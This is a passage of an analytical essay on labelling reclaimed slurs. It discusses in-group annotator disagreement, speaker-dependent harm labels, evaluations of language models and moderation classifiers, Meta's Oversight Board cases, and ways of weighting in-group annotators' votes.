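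In the study without a definition that favoured in-group authors, annotators still wanted far more posts reported when they supposed an outsider had written them. But the gap was 23.5 percentage points, compared with 67 in QueerReclaimLex. Even for the f-word, which appears in both datasets, it was only 28 points. The 67-point gap is best read as the result of applying a rule about authors to posts chosen for their friendly tone, not as an estimate of how much an author's identity matters to gender-queer readers in general.

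Dorn and colleagues infer from their kappa scores, which measure agreement between annotators, that harm is less controversial when the author is in-group. A simpler explanation is that their definition of harm leaves annotators little to decide about in-group authors. Chance and colleagues found no consistent pattern in their annotators' answers about reporting. Agreement, measured by alpha, was higher for out-group authors with the f-word and the b-word, but lower with the n-word.

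### What insiders reject from each other and accept from outsiders

Two of Dorn and colleagues' annotators, who had backgrounds in computational linguistics, also recorded how each post used the slur. When the author was supposedly in-group, posts that applied the slur to another person or to a group were more likely to be labelled harmful. Sarcastic posts were also more likely to be labelled harmful, and two-thirds of them applied the slur to other people. Posts in which the author recalled being called a slur and posts categorised as sexual uses were never labelled harmful.

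These judgements are more informative than the overall gap because the definition did not require them. Under the definition, an in-group author's post that slurs someone else is harmful only if it threatens that person or defends an oppressive system. The annotators either interpreted those criteria broadly or relied on their own sense of what is harmful.

The wording of a post also affected whether annotators labelled it harmful. For 464 posts, both annotators thought the text showed that the author was in-group. One post says that not all members of the group write code and that "some of us are actually really dumb". The scores reported for language models on these posts are possible only if annotators labelled 15 of the 464 harmful, or about 3%. By the same arithmetic, they labelled roughly a third of the other posts harmful. Even when told to suppose that the author was in-group, annotators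 labelled posts harmful if they read like attacks.

Chance and colleagues told their annotators that members of a group can say derogatory things to each other. Their example is a tweet that tells "all you f-words" who quickly bought up concert tickets to perish. Some annotators saw no contradiction between a use being reclaimed and being derogatory. In 600 judgements about n-word posts, annotators said 439 times that the word would be reclaimed if the author were in-group and 276 times that the use was derogatory, so they must have given both answers in at least 115 judgements. But Chance and colleagues told them to assume nothing about the author when judging whether a use was derogatory, so some may have had different speakers in mind for the two answers.

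For out-group authors, Dorn and colleagues found five uses that annotators were less likely to label harmful:

- recalling an occasion when someone used the slur
- answering someone else's insult (counter-speech)
- quoting or paraphrasing another person
- discussing the slur itself
- discussing the group's identity

One post of this kind tells straight creators to stop putting the slur in their "edgy" shows and films. The researchers conclude that outsiders can acceptably use a slur only when they clearly don't mean to disparage anyone. Some of the annotators' apparent tolerance may have been hesitation, though, since across these five uses they chose "uncertain" 221 times for out-group authors and 82 times for in-group authors.

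The allowance for quotation may not extend to the n-word. When Black annotators classed an n-word post as a quotation, they were 56 percentage points more likely to change their decision about reporting it depending on the supposed author than when they classed it as a discussion of identity. Quotations of the f-word and the b-word showed no such increase. Only 71 of the 600 n-word judgements concerned quotations, and Chance and colleagues say the results of this analysis are not statistically significant because the samples are small. If the difference is real, a rule that exempts all quotations would suit some groups better than others.

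### Why insiders disagree

Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven annotators: two who had labelled the n-word, three the f-word and two the b-word. Their accounts suggest that where people grew up, their age and their friends shape what a slur means to them. One woman who had labelled the b-word said that in some countries outside the United States people use it more openly to attack women and keep them subordinate. The other b-word annotator described flippant use by American women and queer people. Both had first known the word mainly as an insult and came across reclaimed uses later, at college or online. They also thought younger speakers were more likely to reclaim it.

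The three people who had labelled the f-word all knew related slurs in their native languages. One found the English word more "chic" than the local ones and linked the difference to class and caste. This person also thought "any word really" could do harm if someone meant it to. Another doubted that a moderator could decide fairly between someone hurt by a post and the people who use the word among themselves, because "different people are just going to have a different emotional response".

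Both interviewees who had labelled the n-word said that their boundaries had shifted as they joined new communities and learned more about the word's history. One had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common. The other noted that Black speakers can use the word with one another and still express another kind of subjugation, such as one based on class.

Both also thought that only Black people should use the n-word, yet the alpha for out-group authors was −0.06. These findings can be compatible, because people can agree that outsiders should not say a word and still disagree about whether software should report every post in which they do. Someone might object to a white fan quoting a lyric but not call it hate speech. The annotators answered a question about moderation, so their disagreement may be partly about what platforms should do.

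Some disagreements had little to do with reclamation. A tweet said that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade* in 2016, while another thought it was nonsense. In other posts the b-word meant an actual dog, or the f-word meant a cigarette. One woman did not want to label posts that also contained slurs for groups she did not belong to. Annotators left almost 12% of the required answers about b-word posts blank, compared with less than 1% for the n-word.

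Chance and colleagues argue that the disagreement is meaningful rather than noise. The interviews support this for some of the disagreement, but the study can't show how much, because nobody labelled the same post twice. Repeated ratings, as in Martinez's study of anti-immigrant tweets, would help settle this.

### Divisions in larger samples

The disagreement found in small annotation studies also appears in a large survey. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans see the state of race relations*, Black women and older Black adults are more likely than other Black adults to say that it is never acceptable for a Black person to use the n-word. Courthouse News reports that half of Black people over 50 and 43% of Black women held this view in the survey, which covered 6,637 US adults in early 2019. Black adults agreed more about white speakers, with 71% telling Pew that it is never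 acceptable for a white person to use the word. The survey asked about the word in general, and people may judge a particular post differently.

In *Word norms and measures of linguistic reclamation for LGBTQ+ slurs*, Edmondson (2022) had 155 British respondents rate 41 words. Women's and men's ratings differed significantly in 118 of 574 comparisons, when chance would produce about 29. In 117 of the 118, women found a slur more offensive, taboo, shocking or negative, had learned it later, or reported being less familiar with it or using it less, including in a reclaimed way. The difference in reclaimed use was especially clear for the f-word. This fits the trans interviewee's view that the word belonged more to cisgender gay men.

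Almost half of Edmondson's respondents were heterosexual, so these figures do not measure disagreement among insiders alone. They still suggest that "LGBTQ+" is too broad a category for judging who is in-group. Where heterosexual and non-heterosexual respondents' ratings differed, the non-heterosexual respondents generally found the slurs less offensive. The exception was a slur for trans people, which they found more offensive. Only 15 respondents were not cisgender, so most of the non-heterosexual respondents did not belong to the group it targets.

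### Community labels for queer slang

A larger dataset covers queer slang in general, mostly words that are not slurs. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, with more than 500 terms such as "slay" and "throw shade". One of the researchers labelled most of the sentences. To check these labels against the community's view, the team asked 33 volunteers to label 20 sentences each. The volunteers had various genders and sexualities, and many were queer, so this check does not compare insiders with outsiders.

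The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and gives higher scores when nearly all the labels are the same.

| Question | Agreement between volunteers and the main annotator (AC1) |
|---|---|
| Does the slang definition fit the sentence? | 0.79 |
| Is the sentence harmful? | 0.66 |
| Does the author belong to the group named? | 0.22 |

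The score for harm looks much better than any in the study by Chance and colleagues, but the task was easier. The public dataset contains only sentences already judged harmless, so volunteers could only confirm or dispute that label. Cohen's kappa for the same comparison is 0 because one set of labels never varied. The result shows that volunteers usually accepted the sentences as harmless, but not that they and the researcher would pick out the same harmful ones.

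About a fifth of the sentences given to volunteers came from a private set that the main annotator had been unsure about. Volunteers labelled most of these harmless. A dataset builder who worries about releasing harmful text may be more cautious than the people whose language the dataset records.

The score of 0.22 for the author's group is a reason to be careful about applying the other two studies to ordinary posts, because those studies told annotators whom to imagine as the author. Without that instruction, annotators would have to infer the author's group themselves, and they might disagree about it even if they agreed on who may use a slur.

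Discussion can raise agreement. In a pilot with 25 sentences, four of the researchers initially agreed on harm in 78% of comparisons and on the author's group in 53%. After discussing their differences and refining the guidelines, they agreed in 88% and 75%. As in QueerReclaimLex, the higher agreement may partly reflect a shared rule.

### Six people from a research network

The annotators were few and unusual. Dorn and colleagues recruited all six of theirs through the network Queer in AI. Chance and colleagues recruited through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML. They wanted people with similar education and knowledge of content moderation, and they do not claim that their findings generalise.

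Such annotators may already worry that moderation silences their communities, which could make them reluctant to have a model report posts. Those who find slurs most painful may also have chosen not to take part. Of the 54 people who answered the screening survey for Chance and colleagues, only 21 completed the labelling. Both effects would make the groups look more tolerant than they are.

The samples may overstate or understate disagreement. Annotators with similar education and jobs might agree more than the wider community does. But some had grown up in different countries and spoke English as a second language, so the annotators might agree less than a group of Americans would. One unusual annotator can also noticeably lower the agreement score, because with six annotators each person belongs to a third of all possible pairs.

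Some of the six QueerReclaimLex annotators were probably not in-group for every slur they judged. Dorn and colleagues define the in-group as the people a slur refers to. Four of the annotators described their own identities. All four identified with "queer", but only two identified with the f-word and one with a slur for trans people.

Neither study had outsiders label the same posts. *GRASP* (2023), a method for analysing disagreement, compares agreement within a group to the group's agreement with everyone else. If both are low, people may find the task hard whatever their group. The alphas in the study by Chance and colleagues are close to the kappa of 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues found when UK annotators, not chosen for their identity, gave their own views. Members of a targeted group could therefore disagree often about reclaimed slurs and still agree more with each other than with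 outsiders. Dorn and colleagues hoped to have Amazon Mechanical Turk workers also label QueerReclaimLex, which would allow this comparison if the workers reported their identities.

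## Should the label depend on who is speaking?

In-group annotators often judge the same post differently depending on who they suppose wrote it. In principle, this is a good reason for labels of reclaimed slurs to depend on the speaker, but doing so is hard in practice. Programs that label posts have so far improved little when given information about authors, and a platform can learn who belongs to a group only by asking its users or guessing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tries to judge the speaker's intention instead and has repeatedly got it wrong.

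### A label with two inputs

An ordinary label depends only on the text, while a speaker-dependent label is a function f(t, g) of the text t and the author's group g, which is either in-group or out-group. The label may still be the same for both groups. An annotator who finds a contemptuous use of the n-word harmful from a Black author will presumably find it harmful from a white one too. But the same annotator might accept the birthday greeting from a Black friend and not from a white stranger.

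African American English rarely needs a label that depends on the speaker. "I saw his ass yesterday" doesn't insult anyone, regardless of who writes it. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect, as in the priming experiment, may help them understand the tweet, but it doesn't change the correct label.

If a moderator doesn't know the author's group, the chance that a post is harmful depends on p, the chance that its author is in-group. The rates of harmful labels that Dorn and colleagues report in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* were 15.5% for a supposed in-group author and 82.4% for an out-group one. For an average post in that dataset, the chance of harm is therefore:

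0.155p + 0.824(1 − p) = 0.824 − 0.669p

The chance of harm falls below one half when p exceeds about 0.48, so a moderator who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad would leave the post up if its author was about as likely as not to be in-group. A moderator who instead thinks removing a harmless post is twice as bad as keeping a harmful one should remove a post only if the chance of harm is above two thirds, which happens when p is below about 0.24.

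The same calculation with the reporting rates from Chance and colleagues gives quite different thresholds.

| Posts | Harmful or reportable, in-group author | Harmful or reportable, out-group author | Leave the post up if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ slurs (Dorn and colleagues) | 15.5% | 82.4% | 0.48 |
| B-word (Chance and colleagues) | 40.7% | 56.3% | 0.40 |
| F-word (Chance and colleagues) | 28.8% | 56.5% | 0.23 |
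| N-word (Chance and colleagues) | 24.2% | 54.3% | 0.14 |

The threshold for the n-word is low because, even when the author was an outsider, only slightly more than half of the annotators' answers favoured reporting the post. A 14% chance that the author is Black is therefore enough to favour not reporting it.

How much the author's group helps predict the label also varies between studies. Suppose half of all authors are in-group, and a program guesses labels without reading the posts. With the rates from Dorn and colleagues, learning each author's group would cut the program's error rate from 49% to 17%. With the average rates from Chance and colleagues, the error rate would fall only from 44% to 38%.

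Neither set of rates would hold on a real platform. Those from Dorn and colleagues depend on which posts were chosen, all of them friendly-seeming, and on a definition of harm aimed mainly at outsiders. The original posts came from people who list non-binary pronouns, so the 82.4% figure describes how annotators judged those sentences when they imagined an outsider writing them. Real outsiders would write different posts, many of them openly hostile.

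The text of a post also affects p, the probability that its author is in-group. An author who calls the targeted group "us" is probably in-group, and one who calls them "those people" probably isn't. A moderator who applied one value of p to every post that contains a slur would ignore this evidence.

### Telling language models who wrote a post

Dorn and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral could use information about a post's author. Much newer models have since replaced all three. In the simplest version, each model received a post and the definition of harm given to the annotators. A second version added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." A third also included four worked examples that explained how to reach the right answer. In one, a trans author recalled a customer who refused to pay because of who was serving her, and the explanation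 was that recalling a slur does no harm.

The table shows results for posts with a supposed in-group author. The last column is an estimate calculated from the other two and the annotators' rate of 15.5%.

| Model and prompt | Flagged posts that annotators also called harmful | Harmful posts that the model flagged | All posts that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no author given | 18% | 97% | 84% |
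| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 31% | 90% | 45% |
| LLaMA 2, no author given | 19% | 90% | 73% |
| LLaMA 2, author and examples | 40% | 78% | 30% |
| Mistral, no author given | 24% | 65% | 42% |
| Mistral, author and examples | 32% | 28% | 14% |

Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 flagged nearly every post. Only 18% of its flags were correct, compared with 15.5% if it had flagged every post. When given both the author's group and the examples, all three models flagged far fewer posts. LLaMA 2 improved the most, while Mistral then missed nearly three quarters of the harmful posts.

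The sentence about the author helped much less without the examples. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. For in-group authors, the sentence raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39 and hardly changed the other two models' scores. This is a poor result, because a model that followed the definition closely should have become much more lenient once it was told that the author was in-group.

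On posts by out-group authors, the sentence raised the scores of GPT-3.5 (from 0.72 to 0.81) and LLaMA 2 (from 0.65 to 0.80) but lowered Mistral's (from 0.46 to 0.32). A program that flagged every out-group post without reading it would have scored about 0.90, higher than all three models, because the author's group predicts the annotators' answers so well on this dataset.

More context did make the models rely less on the particular slur. Without the added context, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's harm scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators. The models' percentages fell when the prompt named the author's group, and fell again when the prompt included the examples.

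### What author biographies add

Posts on real platforms don't come with a statement of the author's group, but many users describe themselves in a short biography. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested whether these biographies help programs recognise reclaimed slurs. Nineteen teams took part. The data were 4,983 social media posts containing LGBTQ+ terms in Italian, Spanish and English. Five native speakers labelled each post as reclaimed or not, and the majority vote determined the final label. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+, so the labels reflect the judgement of a mixed group rather than of the in-group.

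The teams first worked from the posts alone. For Italian and Spanish, they could then add the biographies, which the English data lacked. The published results allow 24 comparisons of a system's scores with and without biographies. With biographies, the score fell in 15 and rose in nine. The largest gain was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest loss was 0.15, and the average change was a loss of 0.02.

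These results are stronger evidence that biographies don't help much than that they do harm. If biographies made no difference, at least 15 of 24 scores would still fall about 15% of the time, and the comparisons are not all independent because several come from the same teams. But the organisers had expected a clear improvement, partly because context had helped considerably in an earlier competition on a different task.

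Many users don't mention group membership in their biographies. One team blamed generic entries such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", and another found that adding the biography diluted the signs of reclamation in the post. In one Spanish example, a user who reclaimed a slur listed only a profession and a city in Colombia.

In Italian, there was also little room for improvement, since the best system already scored 0.90 from the posts alone. In the test data, annotators labelled every use of one respelled Italian slur as reclaimed, but only 5 of 456 uses of "trans". A program could learn to predict these labels from the word alone, without any information about reclamation or the author. The best scores without biographies were lower in Spanish (0.78) and English (0.64), where annotators also agreed less with each other.

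In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used a language model to infer from each post and its author's biography whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or stand in solidarity with it. They trained a second model to reproduce these inferences and combined it with one trained to detect reclaimed slurs. On their own test data, the combined system scored slightly lower than a simpler system that used only the post and biography (0.88 against 0.90 for Italian, and 0.64 against 0.67 for Spanish), but neither difference was statistically significant.

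The language model judged about 40% of the Italian authors to be affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the Italian posts contained a reclaimed slur. Even if every guess was right, at least half of the affiliated authors' posts did not contain one, which may be why this approach failed. Nobody checked the guesses against what the authors would have said about themselves.

### Do moderation systems agree with in-group annotators?

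If newer moderation systems could recognise reclaimed slurs from the text alone, platforms would not need information about authors. *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit from November 2026, tested eight systems on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had collected. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. The other four were general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o. The audit also included Perspective, an older toxicity classifier that its owner is retiring. All nine date from before 2026, and newer models exist.

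The auditors compared each system's answers with the in-group annotators' majority view on whether the slur was reclaimed. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs together. Agreement was best for the b-word and worst for the n-word, where almost every system did worse than chance and the highest kappa was 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Systems built for moderation did about as well as the others.

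Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. The annotators answered as if the author were in-group, but the basic prompt included no information about the author. WildGuard was designed to screen requests to chatbots, and LlamaGuard 3 outputs only whether a text is safe and which hazard it contains, so the auditors had to treat "unsafe" as if it meant "derogatory".

The majority labels are also uncertain. The systems' results follow the same order as the annotators' agreement about reclamation, which was highest for the b-word and no better than chance for the n-word. If a different six Black annotators would have produced different majority labels for the n-word, even an excellent system could not match those labels reliably. The low scores for the n-word are therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the systems than the fact that WildGuard flags everything.

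The auditors also tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory uses and told the model to assume an in-group author. It moved GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Google's Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' labels, but moved two other general-purpose models further away. The models also repeated the definitions' wording when explaining their decisions, whichever label they chose. Because the prompt changed both the definitions and the information about the author, the test can't show which mattered.

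ShieldGemma works from a written policy, so the auditors added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate it. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it flagged fewer posts of both kinds. About 59% of the posts were labelled reclaimed by majority vote, so a system that flagged nothing would have had an F1 of about 0.74. The average estimated chance of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed posts may mean the statement had some of its intended effect, but the auditors conclude that ShieldGemma did not get better at telling the two apart.

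Chance and colleagues had earlier compared Perspective's scores with their annotators' answers, taking account of the supposed author. For each post, they measured the gap between Perspective's score for an attack on someone's identity and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

| Slur | Average gap, out-group author | Average gap, in-group author |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.14 | 0.42 |
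| F-word | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| B-word | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Overall, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' answers better when the annotators assumed an out-group author. Nearly all of this difference comes from posts containing the n-word. Perspective scored every such post at 0.40 or higher, and one of its largest errors was on "this n-word DOUBLED DOWN????", which almost no annotator wanted reported if the author was Black. For posts containing the b-word, the scores matched slightly better when the annotators assumed an in-group author.

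The small gap of 0.14 does not mean that Perspective could recognise which outsiders' posts were hateful. Annotators were split on most n-word posts by supposed outsiders, so the share who wanted a report was usually close to half. By a rough calculation, a program that scored all of these posts 0.54 would have had about the same gap. The larger gap for in-group authors is more informative because it shows that Perspective scored many posts as attacks that Black annotators would not have wanted reported if a Black person had written them.

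### What Meta allows

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy does not mention the speaker's group. It bans content that describes or negatively targets people with slurs, which it defines as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation". It makes exceptions for slurs that people use "self-referentially or in an empowering way" and for quoting slurs to condemn or report them. Meta may remove such a post if the speaker's intention isn't clear.

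"Self-referentially" is close to a membership test, because people who apply a slur to themselves usually belong to the group it targets. "Empowering" is broader and could cover a supportive outsider. Of the philosophical accounts, Bianchi's is closest to the rule. On that account, a friendly use depends on the speaker's attitude, and group membership is one sign of that attitude. Moderators therefore have to judge the speaker's intention instead of their identity, and they can be wrong about either.

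The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered an early test of the exception in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). The case concerns an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture. In November 2021, the account posted pictures of Arabic words that people use against effeminate men. In the caption, written in Arabic and English, the user said that they did not condone the words, had been abused with one of them, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms."

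Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up, and the second removed it. A third restored it when the author appealed, a fourth removed it after another user's complaint, and a fifth upheld the removal. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the case and asked for another review. Meta could not explain the mistakes because it does not require moderators to record their reasons.

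The Board ruled that the post clearly fell under the exceptions. It said that a statement of intent should alert a moderator to a possible exception, though such a statement is not always required or always enough. It also recommended that Meta translate its internal guidance into its moderators' Arabic dialects and explain how it compiles its lists of slurs for different regions. Organisations the Board consulted doubted that anyone can declare a slur reclaimed for everybody, because some people may still hear an insult whatever the speaker intends.

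Meta has continued to make similar mistakes. According to its *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025), the company wrongly removed a performer's video because the caption applied a form of the f-word to the performer. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more wrongful removals, from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India. Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised them.

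Meta could recognise several of these as mistakes without establishing anyone's identity. In Ecuador, a Facebook user greeted a friend with a slur for Indigenous and mestizo people. Meta reasoned that the word is often affectionate there and that the comment was best read that way. The Indian video told the story of a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste slur, and its caption made the historical subject clear. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) says the company also allows slurs in a positive context or to highlight historical realities. This exception is broader than the company's summary of it in the policy.

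These cases cannot show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board chose them as examples of error. The Board has asked Meta to publish the results of its accuracy checks in a form comparable across languages and regions, but Meta had not shared the data by June 2026.

These decisions increasingly depend on software. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Meta employees say the company's AI systems miss nuance and wrongly remove posts, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more violations. Both claims could be true, because reclaimed slurs are a tiny part of what Meta moderates, and a system could make fewer mistakes overall but still do worse on them.

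### Verification, privacy, impostors and equal treatment

Even if in-group membership makes a post less likely to be harmful, a platform may have good reasons not to use it. One is that the platform cannot verify membership. There is no register of who is gay, and people disagree about who belongs to some groups. But a label can depend on the speaker without anyone identifying the speaker. Chance and colleagues asked for one judgement supposing the speaker was in the group and another supposing they were not, and a dataset can store both. Verification matters only when a moderator has to choose between the two labels. Even then, a rough estimate of p may be enough, unless it is close to the threshold.

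Estimating a speaker's identity can itself do harm. A program that infers sexual orientation from someone's posts creates a record that could expose them to their family, their employer or the police. The Oversight Board notes that some countries penalise LGBTQIA+ people's expression. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge risks to privacy and consent, and the risk of stereotyping. They say they used the inferred labels only to train their system and never reported a result for an individual. But the system still has to infer something about each author whenever it classifies a post.

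Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection, because it would support surveillance. One of their interviewees lost access to Facebook Marketplace and attributed this to the word "trans" in their biography. If they were right, a platform had already used a sign of group membership against the person who disclosed it. Profiling would be easier to justify if it made moderation much more accurate, but the MultiPRIDE results give no sign that it does.

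Self-declared membership is less intrusive, but hostile users could lie about it. If membership excused every use of a slur, a bigot could add a rainbow flag to their bio and insult people freely. A rule that protects only friendly uses would give that person little to gain from lying, because it would not excuse insults. In both studies, annotators labelled some posts harmful or reportable even when they assumed the author belonged to the in-group.

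Self-declaration would also remain useful unless false claims were common. If a platform knew nothing else about the people posting, p would be the share of true claims. With the rates from Dorn and colleagues, leaving a post up would remain the better choice as long as more than 48% of the claims were true. Impostors would probably write worse posts than those in the dataset, so the real threshold could be higher. The hardest case is a stranger who sends a friendly-sounding greeting to demean someone. A moderator would probably miss it under any rule that allows the same greeting from a friend.

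Rules that ignore the speaker can also be abused. The user who shared the Arabic post told the Oversight Board that homophobic users often reported the account's content in large numbers. They didn't need to pretend to be gay, because a moderator who reacted to the slur would remove the post.

Some people object to speaker-dependent labels on principle, since a platform that lets one person write a word and punishes another for it seems to treat them unequally because of their race or sexuality. Defenders usually reply that the two people used the word differently. Sabadin and colleagues give an example without slurs. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but not if the child's older sibling sends it about a surprise present. Few people would want a platform to treat both messages alike because the words match.

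The exception can also apply equally to everyone, if all groups may use slurs for themselves. In the American case from 2026, a white rapper responded to a Black opponent's repeated use of the n-word by using "cracker", a slur for white people, in its place. Meta first removed the video but later restored it because the rapper had used the word for himself and his own group. Both rappers therefore received the same exemption for using slurs for their own groups.

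This reply is not fully convincing for people at the edge of a group. The white friend who has permission to use the n-word may mean exactly what a Black friend means, but a rule based on membership would exempt only the Black friend. A rule based on intention would treat them alike, but it is harder to apply. A rule that treated every use of the word the same way would be simpler than either, but it would have to ban friendly uses or allow bigoted ones.

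### Learning about the speaker without profiling

The least intrusive option is to look for evidence in the post itself. People often use slurs in very different sentences when they are attacking someone than when they are reclaiming the word. Sabadin and colleagues cite a pair from HateCheck: "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". A reader can interpret both without knowing anything about the author. But the four systems in the original HateCheck tests correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed uses.

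The later models that Dorn and colleagues tested also made poor use of such evidence. When the prompt did not mention the author, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the posts whose wording had convinced both annotators that the author was in-group, although the annotators had labelled very few of these posts harmful. These models are old, and a better model or a careful person could do more with the same wording. But friends who greet each other with a slur rarely explain themselves, so their posts often contain no such evidence. The Arabic post did include an explanation, and three moderators still voted to remove it.

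People can choose to supply context that the text of a post leaves out. Meta now lets them do so when they appeal against a removal, although it has not told the Oversight Board in which countries and languages. For example, the author of the Turkish-language video from Berlin wrote to the Board that the speaker belonged to the group and had reclaimed the word. Such an explanation concerns one post, and the author chooses how much to reveal. A reviewer can weigh it against the post instead of accepting it as proof.

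The main weakness of an appeal is that it comes after the platform has removed the post. It also puts the burden on the people the platform misjudged, some of whom cannot safely explain themselves. Someone who would face prosecution for being gay is unlikely to tell a company that they are gay to get a joke restored. An appeal helps only if somebody competent reads it, and the employees quoted by Harrison Dupré say that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

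A third option is to let each community set its own norms. A platform could then use the forum, rather than a profile of the author, to estimate whether the author belongs to the targeted group. In a forum where nine in ten members belong to that group, p is about 0.9 before anyone looks at an individual author. With the rates from Dorn and colleagues, the chance that a post is harmful would be about 22%. Members don't have to disclose anything beyond joining the forum, although in some countries even that could be dangerous.

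Chance and colleagues suggest that small models adapted to particular communities could guide such decisions. They are more doubtful about settings that let each user choose what to see. A setting that hides every post with the n-word would also hide its friendly uses, and one user in an earlier study pointed out that this would be a particular problem for African Americans. One of their own interviewees worried that a system guided by its users can spread a false claim if enough of them agree with it.

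*Policy Over Purpose* suggests that software decide only the cases that do not depend on the speaker, that people review the rest, and that communities help write the policy. This would keep programs from making the decisions they handle worst, but it requires many reviewers who know the communities concerned. Local norms also work best when a post stays where its author put it. If someone shares a joke from a queer forum with strangers, the platform has to decide whether the forum's norm still applies.

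## How can in-group annotators' labels be given more weight?

A developer who wants in-group annotators to count for more can multiply their votes, recruit more of them, or train a model to predict how they would label posts they haven't seen. Multiplying votes costs nothing, but it makes the result depend on very few people. Recruiting more annotators avoids that problem but costs money. Models can estimate some groups' average views fairly well, but they are worse at predicting how a group differs from everyone else, which is what in-group weighting most needs.

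### What a heavier vote costs

Suppose ten annotators label a post. Six of the eight outsiders mark it offensive, and neither of the two insiders does. By majority vote the post is offensive, six to four. In-group weighting counts each insider's label w times, so the offensive share becomes:

6 / (8 + 2w)

When w exceeds 2, the share drops below one half and the verdict changes. At w = 4, the two insiders together count as much as the eight outsiders, and the share is 0.375.

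The weighted result is also noisier, because it rests more heavily on two people. The effective number of annotators is the number of equally weighted people whose average would be as precise:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

At w = 4 this is 16² / (8 × 1² + 2 × 4²), or 6.4.

| Weight on each insider | Offensive share | Insiders' share of the total weight | Effective number of annotators |
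|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 (a tie) | 33% | 9 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 50% | 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 67% | 4.2 |

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of annotators, so a drop from 10 to 6.4 makes the typical error 25% larger. This assumes that annotators judge independently and that labels vary as much in one group as in the other.

At w = 4, a single insider can decide the outcome. If one of the two insiders had marked the post offensive, the share would have been 0.625 instead of 0.375. Suppose 80% of all insiders would find the post harmless. Two chosen at random would both call it harmless only 64% of the time, so with the same eight outsiders the panel would call the post offensive more than a third of the time. An 80% majority is realistic because two insiders would then agree 68% of the time, which is within the 61% to 70% estimated for Chance and colleagues'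 annotators when they assumed the author was in the group.

Ignoring outsiders' labels is often a mistake when only two of the ten annotators are insiders, even if the developer wants to know only what insiders think. If opinion is fairly evenly divided, the plain average of all ten labels will usually be closer to the true in-group share than the two insiders' average, unless the groups differ by more than about 37 percentage points. Below that gap, including the outsiders reduces noise by more than it adds bias. With 20 insiders and 80 outsiders, the break-even gap falls to about 12 points. Most measured differences between rater pools are smaller than either figure, though the gap on a particular reclaimed slur could be much larger.

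### Recruiting more insiders

A panel of five in-group and five out-group annotators gives each group half the weight. Each annotator's vote counts equally, so the effective number of annotators stays at ten.

Suvarna and colleagues built ModelCitizens this way. They recruited 828 US residents through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and matched them to posts by the identities they reported. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B separately on three versions of the labels and tested how often each resulting model matched the in-group annotators on 669 other posts. The comparison between the versions is still useful, although newer models exist.

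| Labels used for training | Accuracy against in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group only | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group only | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on human labels of any kind. Training on in-group labels did better than training on out-group labels by 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, but better than training on the combined vote by only about two posts. The test should have favoured in-group training, since it was scored against in-group labels. The combined vote may have come so close partly because it already gave in-group annotators half the weight, far more than they would have in an ordinary pool.

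The labels used to score the models were noisy. Three people labeled each post, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group the posts were about. Results for single groups are even less reliable. On posts about Black people, the model trained on in-group labels scored 71.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such training, scored 74.6%. The test had about 71 such posts, so this is a difference of two posts.

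Suvarna and colleagues also showed annotators some posts inside a short machine-written conversation. Insiders and outsiders then disagreed less about posts concerning Black and Asian people, and more about posts concerning the other six groups. Some of the apparent gap between Black annotators and outsiders may therefore come from missing context, which a project could supply without changing its annotators. Real conversations might have a different effect.

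### Choosing a jury

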